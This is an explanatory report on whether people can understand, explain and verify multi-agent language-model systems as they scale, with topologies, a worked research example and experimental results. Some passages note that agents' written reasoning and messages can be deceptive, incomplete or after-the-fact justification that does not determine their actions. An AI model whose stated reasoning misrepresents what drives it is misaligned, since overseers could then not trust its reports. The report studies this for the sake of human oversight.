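# Human understanding of multi-agent AI systems as their capability grows

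## What multi-agent AI systems are and what it means to understand them

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents, from two to thousands, that work on a task together. Each agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) running inside software that lets it search the web, run code or edit files. Developers use these systems for work they can split up, such as searching many sources at once or changing several files of a program.

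Whether people understand these systems better as the systems become more capable may depend on what they want to understand: the models, how the agents worked together, or what the agents produced. People can also check that a result is correct without knowing how the agents reached it, so better-checked results do not by themselves show better understanding.

### Agents and the records they leave

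The word "agent" has several meanings in the industry. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which a language model directs its own steps and tool use, from workflows, in which prewritten code fixes the order of the steps.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's operation as a loop. The model produces a plan for making progress on the task, the agent acts through one of its tools, the outcome returns to the model as new input, and the loop repeats. The report adds that a word such as "plan" describes a pattern in the output and does not imply human-like thought.

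*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same loop mathematically. An agent has a history *h*, which begins with the task. The language model supplies the decision function π, which turns the history into an action *a* = π(*h*). The environment E returns an observation *o* = E(*a*), and the software appends the pair (*a*, *o*) to the history before the next step. When the history grows too long for the model, the software cuts part of it. To explain an action, a reader therefore needs the history as it stood at that step, which may not include everything the agent has encountered.

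Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. It is also called a trace or trajectory. In a multi-agent system, each agent has its own transcript. Transcripts usually include chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. This text is convenient to read, but Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that a fluent rationale may not reflect the computation that produced the output.

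Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as a group of agents that can affect one another's actions or knowledge. They may do this through messages in ordinary language, structured calls from one program to another, or a file that several agents read and edit. The agents can all have the same design. Developers can run one design many times, and each running copy has its own history and counts as an agent.

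An orchestrator is an agent or program that assigns work to other agents and combines their results. A swarm is a large group of agents, often copies of one model, that organise much of their own work. The word "swarm" can also cover groups under central direction, such as the "orchestrated specialist swarm" described in an OpenAI guide for engineers.

### One question from request to answer

In an invented example, a transport planner asks a research system which of three towns, Arden, Belford and Corley, had the largest percentage rise in bus ridership in the year after it abolished fares. The system has a lead agent (the orchestrator), three searchers and a checker.

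The lead agent receives the request and, in its chain of thought, plans to use one searcher per town. Each searcher will find the ridership totals for the full years before and after the change, and return the percentage with a source. The lead agent saves this plan to a separate memory, then creates the searchers and gives each its own written instruction.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product with this structure. Each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. In early versions, the lead agent sometimes gave only a short instruction, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

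In the planner's case the instructions are clear, and the three searchers start work at the same time. The Arden searcher finds the bus operator's annual table and returns a rise of 12%. The Corley searcher does the same and returns 9%. The Belford searcher finds the right table, but the file does not load, so it takes a rise of 31% from a newspaper article. That figure compares the first free month with the same month a year earlier. The searcher notes the difference in its chain of thought, but its message to the lead agent contains only the figure and a link.

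The lead agent ranks Belford first, drafts an answer and passes it to the checker with the sources. The checker opens each source and confirms that the figure in the draft appears there. The article contains the 31% figure, so the draft passes, and the planner receives the answer "Belford" with three citations. The table that did not load would have given a full-year rise of 10%, and the correct answer is Arden.

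Anthropic's product has a comparable last step, in which a "CitationAgent" goes through the documents and the draft to find where each claim comes from. Identifying the source of a claim does not establish that the claim is true, or that the figure measures what the user asked about.

### Five common arrangements

A multi-agent system's topology is the pattern of which agents can communicate with each other. Kim and colleagues distinguish a single agent and four kinds of group. In the table, *n* is the number of agents apart from any orchestrator, *k* the number of steps each agent takes, *r* the number of rounds an orchestrator runs, and *d* the number of rounds of debate.

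| Arrangement | Who can message whom | How the answer comes about | Model calls, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | One loop does everything | *k* |
| Independent agents | Each agent to a program or agent that pools the answers | The pooling step joins the separate outputs | *n* × *k* |
| Central coordinator | The orchestrator and each agent | The orchestrator divides the work and combines the results | *r* × *n* × *k* |
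| Peer-to-peer | Every agent and every other | The agents exchange views until they agree or the rounds run out | *d* × *n* × *k* |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each agent, plus some agents directly | The orchestrator combines results after some direct exchange | *r* × *n* × *k*, plus the direct exchanges |

A single agent would work through the planner's three towns one at a time. Everything it found would go into one history, so the remark about the monthly figure could still be available when the model wrote the answer, though the model might not use it.

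Kim and colleagues' pooling step only joins the agents' outputs, without comparing them or taking a vote. *Building effective agents* describes two broader practices: "sectioning", where each model handles its own part of a task, and "voting", where several models attempt the whole task and a program compares the results. Three agents could each cover one town, or each answer the planner's full question. Independent agents are a borderline case of a multi-agent system, since none of them affects what another does. Kim and colleagues include them to isolate what parallel work achieves without communication.

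The planner's system has a central coordinator. In the product Anthropic described in 2025, the lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish before continuing. It could not steer them while they worked, and they could not coordinate with one another. In a peer-to-peer group, the Corley searcher could have asked the Belford searcher whether its 31% covered a full year. A hybrid would also allow that question, but the lead agent would still divide the work.

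Controlled experiments can compare how well these arrangements perform. The topology also affects where a person should look to understand a run. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the strategic direction of the agents' work. With a central coordinator, much of the direction is in one transcript, the orchestrator's. In a peer-to-peer group, the agents direct the work through the same messages they use to exchange findings, and a reader has to piece the direction together from many transcripts.

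The number of possible channels also grows quickly. A coordinator with 100 agents has 100 links to them, whereas 100 agents that can all message one another form 4,950 pairs. Most pairs may never exchange a message, but a reader cannot know that in advance.

### The model, the process and the product

Suppose the planner learns that the answer is wrong and asks why the system chose Belford. The question could be about the model inside the agents, how the agents reached the result, or the product itself.

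An explanation of the model would show how the network's numerical internal states led the Belford searcher, given that history, to produce a search for newspaper articles, and why the remark about the monthly figure did not reach the message. The three searchers are copies of one model, so the same explanation might apply to all of them, but it would not be enough by itself to tell us that the problem arose in the search for Belford.

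The process is the sequence of instructions, tool results and messages. At this level, the explanation is that a file failed to load, so a searcher substituted a source that measured something else and did not mention the difference in its message. The checker then compared figures only with the sources in the draft. A person can follow this without knowing anything about neural networks.

The product is the answer with its citations. Understanding it means knowing what "up 31%" refers to and whether the cited article supports the ranking. For a computer program, it would mean knowing how the code works, and for a mathematical proof, why each step follows. The record of the process may not match the product. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose transcript may end with a statement that the flight is booked, while the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists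 in the airline's database.

Zhu and colleagues argue that even good explanations of each agent would not add up to an explanation of the whole process. The tools for explaining components produce different kinds of results: one highlights the parts of an image that influenced a model, another gives weights to words, and a log lists actions. These results have no common unit, so a person cannot add them together. Errors can also affect later steps. In their example, a mistake in perception at step *t* narrows the reasoning at step *t* + 2, affects the choice of tool at *t* + 4 and causes a visible failure only at *t* + 7. An explanation of the action at any one step leaves out the earlier steps that led to it. When a system serves many users at once, it is also difficult to tell which request an event belonged to.

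Their clearest example is SHAP, a widely used method that divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. It compares the output with and without each input, across all 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible subsets of *n* inputs. The planner's five agents form 32 subsets. Half of these leave out the lead agent, without which there are no searchers and no answer. The comparison is meaningless for those subsets because the agents depend on one another and cannot replace one another.

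This argument is based on the structure of the methods, not on measurement. It applies most clearly to tools built for single models, and it does not establish how much a patient reader could understand from five complete transcripts. Anthropic's engineers came to a similar view from practice. They found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably alter the subagents' behaviour, and concluded that developers have to understand the interactions as well as the individual agents.

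### Interpretability, comprehension and verification

In ordinary speech, a person "understands" a system if its workings are visible, if they can explain it, or sometimes just if its results prove correct. In the planner's case, any one of these conditions can be met without the others.

Interpretability is the extent to which a system's behaviour can be explained with the available tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings. The wider sense is necessary for groups of agents because much of what needs explaining happens between models. Comprehension is what a particular person can correctly predict, explain or repair. Verification means establishing that a result is correct.

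Imagine that the planner's system saves all five transcripts and has a tool that marks every change of source. Its process is then highly interpretable, but if the planner reads only the final answer, she comprehends none of it. A colleague who has never seen a transcript may still have noticed, after months of use, that the system turns to newspapers when official files fail, and that its figures then tend to mix months with years. He can predict some of its errors, although he cannot explain a particular run.

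The planner can check the answer without either kind of knowledge. She asks the three bus operators for their full-year totals, works out the percentages and finds that Arden comes first. If the system had answered "Arden", the same calculation would have confirmed it. Either way, she would know nothing about how the agents had worked.

An engineer who reads all five transcripts has comprehension without verification. She can explain why each step followed from the one before and could repair the fault, for example by requiring every searcher to state the period its figure covers. She still does not know whether Belford is the right answer, because the transcripts don't show the full-year rise there, which might have been 5% or 40%.

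What counts as verification depends on what someone set out to establish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes verification as "Assessing if the system works as specified", and treats it separately from defining the system's purpose. That description concerns whole systems, but the distinction also applies to a single answer. The checker verified that the sources contained the figures. Anthropic calls this a groundedness check and lists it beside checks of whether an answer covers the key facts and whether its sources are authoritative. Checking the figures against the operators' tables would have caught the error. But if the planner had really wanted to know which town gained the most passengers, no check of the figures would help, since a small town can have the largest percentage increase while gaining the fewest passengers.

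Whether a person understands something is harder to establish than whether a percentage is correct, because a person may find an explanation clear and still be unable to use it. Zhu and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, which researchers could at least score. They would need separate scores for understanding of the model, the process and the product. The engineer might predict the searchers' next mistake but not know whether 31% is a plausible rise for a town of Belford's size, while the planner, who has never opened a transcript, might immediately see that the figure is implausible.

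## Theoretical reasons to expect understanding to fall behind or keep up

Understanding falls behind capability when a system's results improve but a person with the same hours and tools can correctly predict, explain or repair less of what it does. This might happen in multi-agent systems because the possible channels between agents multiply, explanations of single actions may not explain a whole run, and people cannot read any faster than before. People might keep up because agents write down information that could stay internal to a single model, people may be able to study a divided system one part at a time, and the systems can help explain their own behavior. Most of these arguments concern how agents reach a result.

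### Channels between agents

A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible two-way channels, because each agent can pair with *n* − 1 others and each channel joins two agents. Ten agents have 45 possible channels, and 100 agents have 4,950.

Frederick Brooks applied the same formula to people in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects. If every part of a job has to be coordinated with every other part, three workers need three times as much pairwise communication as two, and four workers need six times as much.

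*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) counts how often agents read one another's messages. When each of *n* agents reads the latest message from every other agent, a round of debate involves *n*(*n* − 1) readings. The paper compares this with a design in which a leader consults at most *k* agents per round. Each consulted agent reads the leader's message and the leader reads each reply, so a round involves at most 2*k* readings, however large the group is. The table shows both counts, with *k* = 3.

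| Agents | Possible two-way channels | Links to a central coordinator | Readings per round, everyone reads everyone | Readings per round, leader consults three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 90 | 6 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 | 9,900 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 6 |

Developers can therefore avoid most of the growth in channels by choosing a sparse topology. However, a diagram of who messages whom can understate how connected the agents are. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) points out that agents in a sparse star may still all see the overall state of the task if they share an environment. If the planner's three searchers had kept their notes in one shared file, the Belford searcher could have influenced the other two without messaging them.

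The number of channels is a poor measure of difficulty by itself. A thousand channels that carry the same routine update may be easier to follow than five agents revising one another's plans. Researchers could test whether more channels make a system harder to understand by varying how many pairs of agents communicate while keeping the number of agents and the amount of text constant. If people explain what the agents did less accurately when more pairs communicate, the channels themselves add difficulty. If accuracy stays the same, the difficulty probably comes from the amount of text.

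### Explaining each action without explaining the run

Zhu and colleagues argue that explaining each action separately does not explain a whole run. This is especially relevant to systems that serve many users at once. When such a system fails, an investigator may have thousands of explanations of individual components and still have to work out whether an agent made a bad decision or users' requests were competing for computing resources. Existing tools also do not show which stored memories an agent retrieved or ignored, or which message another agent misread.

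The more defensible reading of the argument is that explanations of single actions are insufficient without a record of how each action affected the next. The argument could also mean that some failures would remain unexplained even with a complete account of the agents and their interactions, but it does not establish that. In the planner's case, the five transcripts together explain the error.

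The economist Herbert Simon, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), similarly described complex systems as ones whose overall behavior can be hard to infer even from the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction. On this view, the difficulty is practical, and better tools could reduce it.

A single model poses a similar difficulty. Drawing on studies of models' internal workings, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that many parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others, produce a model's output, and that these mechanisms can reinforce, inhibit or replace one another. Explaining one mechanism may therefore not explain the output. Replacing a group of agents with a single, more capable model would move the problem inside the network, where there are no messages to read.

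Zhu and colleagues recommend building test systems with planted failures, which could also be used to test their argument. One group of engineers would receive an explanation of every action, while another would also receive a record of which actions influenced which. If both groups found the planted failures equally often, explanations of individual actions would be more useful than Zhu and colleagues expect. Their argument would gain support if the second group found more of them and its advantage grew with the length of the run.

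### Reading time

A developer can pay for more agents, but this doesn't give a person more time to read what they write. If 100 agents each send 50 messages of 100 words, they produce 500,000 words. At an assumed speed of 240 words a minute, one person would need about 35 hours to read them, which is roughly a working week with no time to check anything. The full transcripts would take longer, since they also contain tool results and chain of thought. With 1,000 agents writing at the same rate, the messages alone would take nearly ten weeks.

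Ten people could divide the 500,000 words and finish in three and a half hours. But the cause of a failure might be in one person's share and its effects in another's, so the readers would have to compare notes, and ten readers form 45 pairs. Brooks also observes that every worker has to learn a project's goals and plan, and that this training cannot be divided among them, so each of the ten readers would need to know what the agents were trying to do.

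The calculation assumes that understanding a run requires reading all of it, which is often unnecessary. A random 5% sample of the messages would take under two hours to read. If a fault affected one message in twenty, the sample would contain about a dozen examples, but if a single message caused the failure, the sample would have a 95% chance of missing it. A reader can also search for particular words, but needs some idea of what to look for. An AI system could summarise the whole run, though AI analysts also make errors.

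Limited reading time is therefore a bigger obstacle to finding rare events than to learning how the agents usually behave. Researchers could measure how much bigger by giving people two hours, a search tool and summaries, and asking them to find known faults in records of increasing length. If people found the same share of faults in five million words as in 50,000, reading speed would not be the main constraint. If they still found common faults but missed more of the isolated ones, the argument would hold for cases where a single message matters.

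### What agents have to write down

A single model can compare two items without writing out the comparison. If two agents split the work, they have to pass their contributions to each other through messages or shared files. People can read these unless the agents use latent communication, in which they exchange numerical internal states instead of text.

In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) build on this to argue for using groups of agents in artificial-life research, which studies lifelike behaviour in artificial systems. Many older models in that field consist of very simple parts, such as cells on a grid that each follow a rule from a small table. The experimenter can understand every part, and the complexity comes from how the parts interact. A language-model agent is far too complicated to understand in this way, but the experimenter can question it and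 read what it writes.

They list six kinds of evidence about an agent:

- its behaviour across many inputs
- the inputs or components responsible for a particular output
- the concepts represented in its network
- the circuits that carry out a computation
- its written reasoning and its answers to questions
- the traces it leaves in a shared environment, such as files and tool calls

Written reasoning, answers and shared traces make a group of agents unusually open to inspection. An experimenter can also edit an agent's memory file and run the system again to see what changes. *Conversable Complexity*, a perspective paper, does not measure how well people understand such groups. Najarro and colleagues warn that what agents write can be deceptive or incomplete, and recommend comparing it with other kinds of evidence.

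Messages between agents are incomplete almost by design. In their study of scaling, Kim and colleagues describe a "coordination tax": a group has to compress its members' findings into messages, and some information is lost. Compression keeps the messages short enough for a person to read, but it also removed the remark about Belford's monthly figure.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies 456 traces in which agents failed to effectively exchange reasoning or respond to it. In 156 of them, agents accepted weak reasoning or made poor use of strong evidence, and in 98 they interpreted the task or its terms differently. Only 29 involved one part of the system failing to clearly communicate relevant information it held. A patient reader could notice many of these failures, but an omission is visible only if the missing information appears elsewhere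 in the trace, so the figure of 29 may be too low.

Part of a message can also be lost without warning after an agent sends it, a failure described in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026). Conventional distributed software uses structured protocols to detect many such errors, but agents often exchange open-ended text that each interprets for itself. A message that arrives complete may still be false. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "communication hallucinations" for exchanges that appear meaningful but contain inaccurate or fabricated information.

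An agent's stated reasons may also be wrong. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' written plans can be plausible after-the-fact justifications that do not determine what happens. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) examined how agents' reasons relate to their actions in simulated poker games. The agents wrote out their reasoning, stated a decision after a fixed label, and then acted.

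The agents nearly always did what they said they would do. Their actions contradicted the decision labelled in their response in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, although only 62% of DeepSeek's responses contained the label. A cruder method, which inferred the decision from phrases in the reasoning, gave mismatch rates of 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. Wang attributes most of that apparent mismatch to the method, which often picked up an option the agent had mentioned only in passing.

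The decisions followed less reliably from the reasoning. Wang prompted Haiku to write its estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance that would justify paying to stay in the hand, its rule for choosing an action, and its decision. In one case the estimate was 42%, the minimum was 16.7%, and the rule was to raise if the estimate exceeded the minimum by more than five percentage points. Haiku called instead, describing its hand as marginal.

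About a third of the 653 errors that Wang could classify were of this kind, and 99.5% of those were in the cautious direction. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically reduced them from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

A person could therefore predict these agents' actions well from their stated decisions, but less well from their stated reasons. A person who noticed the bias towards caution could correct for it. But agreement between text and action does not show that the text caused the action. Wang's agents were also not writing to colleagues who depended on what they wrote.

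Researchers can test this more directly by editing messages and memory files. If they remove a stated reason and the agents that received it change their actions as expected, something in the text probably affected what the agents did. If the agents act as before, reading the message would have given a false impression of why they acted. The argument would also be weaker if people who read the messages predicted the agents' next actions no better than people who saw only the previous actions.

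### Studying a system in parts

Simon thought that people can understand many complex systems because those systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions between their subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run, so an observer can ignore the details of what happens inside the others.

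His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between the rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours it is nearly uniform within each room, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building has almost the same temperature. Once the temperature has evened out within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building behaves.

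Simon expressed this as a matrix of coefficients *r*<sub>*ij*</sub>. Each coefficient is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. The coefficient is zero if the cubicles have no common wall, large if a partition within a room separates them, and at most a small number ε if a wall between rooms separates them. When the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large values fall into square blocks along the diagonal.

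Developers could give a group of agents a similar structure. Suppose 100 agents form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders communicate with other teams. There are then 495 possible channels, 450 within the teams and 45 between the leaders, which is a tenth of the 4,950 in a fully connected group. A person could read the leaders' reports first and open a team's transcripts only if its report looked wrong.

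*MyAG* (2026), a framework for designing agent systems, supports this kind of construction. In its example, one sub-system finds and downloads a research paper, another analyses the file, and a higher-level system connects them. *Semantic Fusion* (2026) simulated 200 agents to test how much communication they need if they receive updates only on topics they subscribe to. When each agent subscribed to a random tenth of the topics, communication fell by more than 85%. The simulation fixed the overlap between agents in advance, so it does not show how often real tasks divide this cleanly.

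Even a few messages between teams may have a large influence, because a false statement may not average out the way differences in temperature do. One short message from the Belford searcher was enough to change the answer, and a person relying on the searchers' reports would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

Some parts of a system may also have strong links to almost everything else. Simon made an exception for consumers in his account of the economy, because consumption is closely connected to most industries. A shared memory file or an orchestrator could be connected to most agents in the same way. Since the sub-systems in *MyAG* can use the same underlying model, they could also make the same mistake without exchanging any messages. Agreement between them would then be weak evidence that they were right.

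Single models may also have parts that people could study separately. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks involving language and formal, social and physical reasoning. Tasks that use the same network in the human brain tended to use overlapping neurons in the language models, while tasks that use different brain networks used distinct neurons. The advantage of a group of agents is that people know some of the boundaries between its parts in advance and can read the messages that cross them.

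To test whether a group is nearly decomposable, researchers could change one team's input and observe the other teams. Simon's account would fit if the other teams changed little, or changed only in ways a reader would expect from the first team's report. For human understanding, the important comparison is between people who read only the reports and people who also read the transcripts. If both sets of readers predicted the group's results and failures equally well, studying the group in parts would be reasonable.

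### Asking the system to explain itself

A person who does not understand a run can ask the system about it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Been Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes taking this further with "agentic interpretability", in which a model actively helps a person to understand it over several turns of conversation. The model keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the person understand it better. The paper contrasts this approach with "inspective" methods, which examine the inside of the network.

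One of their hypothetical examples is a chess tutor that infers that a player understands sacrifices but has trouble with complex positions, then designs puzzles that gradually introduce a strategy unknown to human players. The idea extends earlier research in which grandmasters learned new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing program. If such teaching works, growing capability could directly improve human understanding, because a more capable model might also be a better teacher.

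It is difficult to evaluate how well a model teaches a person because the person's replies are part of the method. Been Kim and her co-authors call this the "human-entangled-in-the-loop" problem. Two people starting with the same question may ask different follow-ups and receive different explanations, and small changes in wording can also change the model's answers substantially. Researchers would struggle to repeat a conversation or isolate what made it successful. The person might also be unable to check some of what the model teaches.

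Nobody can measure a person's mental picture of a model directly, so the paper suggests substitutes. Let *x* be an input to the model, *y* an output, and *c* = *f*(*x*, *y*) a property of interest, such as whether the model would rate that output highly. After the conversation, the person predicts the property for new examples, and researchers compare each prediction *ĉ* with the true value *c*. Someone who has learned that the model favours flowery language should predict its ratings more accurately than before. Where researchers cannot obtain *c*, they can measure success at a task instead, for example by checking whether a chess player's rating improves.

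Another possible measure is whether the person can use what they learned to make the model perform better, though the paper acknowledges that an improved model does not necessarily show improved understanding. Researchers could also use language models in place of human learners, which would be quicker and cheaper, but people would eventually have to take the test because the purpose is to teach them.

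A model that teaches people about itself may be wrong. Been Kim and her co-authors say that models have little insight into why they sometimes perform well and sometimes badly. For example, a model may handle long inputs poorly without being able to identify this as the problem. The researchers also consider inspective methods more suitable for high-stakes safety work, where a model might be deceptive. They suggest combining the two approaches by altering parts of the network during the conversation and comparing the model's explanation with the observed effects.

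Queloz and Beckmann argue that a clear explanation is weaker evidence of competence at related tasks when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a person. We usually expect a person who explains something well to be good at related tasks too, such as predicting or diagnosing it, but a language model's explanations and its other abilities may depend on different mechanisms.

The proposal also concerns conversation with one model, and a group of agents adds another difficulty. If the planner asked the lead agent why the system chose Belford, the lead agent could answer only from the information it had, which did not include the failed file or the searcher's remark about the monthly figure. It could describe its own history accurately and still explain the error incorrectly, unless it went back to the searcher's transcript.

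A fair test would compare people who question the system with people who spend the same time reading its transcripts. Both groups would predict what the system does in new cases, and researchers would check those predictions against its actual behaviour. Better predictions from the people who questioned the system would be evidence that the teaching works. If they became more confident but predicted no better, the explanations would have persuaded them without improving their understanding.

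## Controlled experiments on what additional agents contribute

It helps to know how much a group of agents adds to what one agent can do before asking whether people can keep up with the group. The group's score alone does not show this, because the score also depends on the model and on how much compute the group used.

### Three causes of a higher score

BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure information on the web. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's documents, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 84.3 as a single agent and 88.5 as a multi-agent system, while Mythos 5 scores 88.0 and 93.3. The Mythos 5 multi-agent system therefore scores 9.0 points higher than a single Opus 4.8 agent. Changing the model accounts for 3.7 of these points, and changing to a multi-agent system accounts for 5.3. The table does not include compute budgets, so the 5.3 points could come from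 coordination or from extra compute.

Let *S*(*m*, *c*, *a*) be the score of model *m* with compute *c* in arrangement *a*. The difference between a group using a new model and a single agent using an old one is then the sum of three parts:

- model: *S*(new, small, single) − *S*(old, small, single)
- compute: *S*(new, large, single) − *S*(new, small, single)
- coordination: *S*(new, large, group) − *S*(new, large, single)

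The last part is the coordination gain. To measure it, researchers need to compare the group with a single agent that uses the same model and the same total compute.

The answer also depends on how the single agent uses that compute. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares several ways of using 12 agent-hours on a machine-learning task. One agent scored 52.0 on average after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Teams of two scored 57.4 after six hours, and the better of two agents working separately for six hours scored 57.6. The teams therefore beat one long run by 4.7 points but trailed two separate attempts by 0.2, which means that nearly all of their advantage at this size came from having a second attempt.

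At 120 agent-hours, teams of two scored 75.5 and separate six-hour agents scored 71.4, but the team figure is the best of only ten runs. Curves fitted to the same data put the separate agents slightly ahead, by 71.6 to 69.8. The six-hour scores also come from agents that were working to a twelve-hour plan.

Taking the better of two results also requires a way to tell which is better. The machine-learning task has a numerical score for this, but the transport planner, given one answer of "Arden" and another of "Belford", would have had to check the figures herself.

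Many comparisons do not give single agents and teams the same budget. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared the two on a coding benchmark, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only Sol at medium effort showed a statistically significant difference in score. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams beat single agents on another coding benchmark, but at a substantially higher cost, and the gains were largest on the easier tasks. These results are useful to a developer choosing a product, but they cannot show how much of a gain comes from coordination and how much from extra spending.

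### A study of 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of coordination by using the same prompts and tools in each of the five arrangements described earlier. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, giving 45 configurations per benchmark. On two other benchmarks they tested only eight models, because Anthropic had withdrawn one, giving 40 configurations per benchmark and 260 in total.

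The table shows the average success rate of the single agents on each benchmark, and the best and worst group results relative to it.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | Central coordinator, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | Peer-to-peer, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
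| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | Peer-to-peer, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Central coordinator, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The percentages for groups are relative changes. On Finance Agent, a central coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, independent agents reduced it from 56.8% to 17.0%. Across all the benchmarks and group arrangements, the average change was −0.3%.

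Kim and colleagues attribute the two extremes to how easily the work divides. For a question about a merger, one agent can study the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the effect on its operations, and the orchestrator can combine their findings. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the wall. A group with a coordinator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

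The budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But according to their technical appendix, a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three agents in a peer-to-peer group could take 27 (3 × 3 × 3) and three agents under a coordinator could take 45 (3 × 5 × 3). The paper also reports almost the same overall success rate for single agents and groups with a coordinator, but about a third as much success per 1,000 tokens for the groups. This would be impossible if both had used the same number of tokens.

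Some of the 80.8% gain may therefore come from extra compute. The losses on PlanCraft are harder to explain by a difference in compute, since the groups did much worse even though they had higher step limits.

### Less benefit when a single agent does well

Kim and colleagues conclude that groups tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They derive this threshold from a regression, a formula that estimates the success rate from properties of the model, the task and the arrangement. The terms that determine it are

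0.040 log(1 + *n*) − 0.236 *P* log(1 + *n*),

where *n* is the number of agents and *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. Additional agents raise the estimate when 0.040 − 0.236*P* is positive, so when *P* is below 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.170. Converted back to an ordinary success rate, this is about 45%.

The threshold is imprecise because the 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second coefficient were exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

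The evidence for any such effect is also weaker when the analysis corrects for similarity among results from the same benchmark. The *p*-value of the term that combines *P* with the number of agents rises from 0.004 to 0.105. Kim and colleagues still call the loss of benefit their most robust finding, because the single agent's success rate remains significant by itself (*p* = 0.004). But the coefficient for that rate is positive, which only indicates that tasks on which single agents do well are also easier for groups.

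The other evidence for the threshold is mixed. It correctly classified 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Three newer models also fit the pattern on BrowseComp-Plus, where single agents succeeded on 45%, 36% and 34% of tasks and the best groups improved on those rates by 6.7%, 38.9% and 41.2% respectively. But on Workbench, a peer-to-peer group gained 5.6% over a single agent that already scored 62.9%. Some decline in gains is also unavoidable when researchers express them as a percentage of the single agent's score, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time cannot improve by more than about 11%.

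*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) applies the 45% rule to airline, retail and telecom customer service. Groups did worse than single agents in 12 of 13 combinations of model and industry, and the average change was −30.5 percentage points. In two combinations, the single agent was entirely below the threshold, so the rule predicted a gain, but groups did worse in both. About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations the agents did not finish.

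A low single-agent score is therefore not enough to make a group worthwhile. The work also has to divide well, and a developer may not know whether it does before trying it.

### Error amplification and prediction

Kim and colleagues define "error amplification" as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, and estimate it by analysing tokens in the transcripts. They report a factor of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for groups with a central coordinator, compared with 1 for a single agent.

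Task-level amplification compares failure rates directly. It is *E*<sub>group</sub>/*E*<sub>single</sub>, where *E* = 1 − *P* and *P* here is the ordinary success rate. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Using their overall success rates, independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18, so the earlier figure of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. For groups with a coordinator, the ratio is 53.7/53.4, or 1.01.

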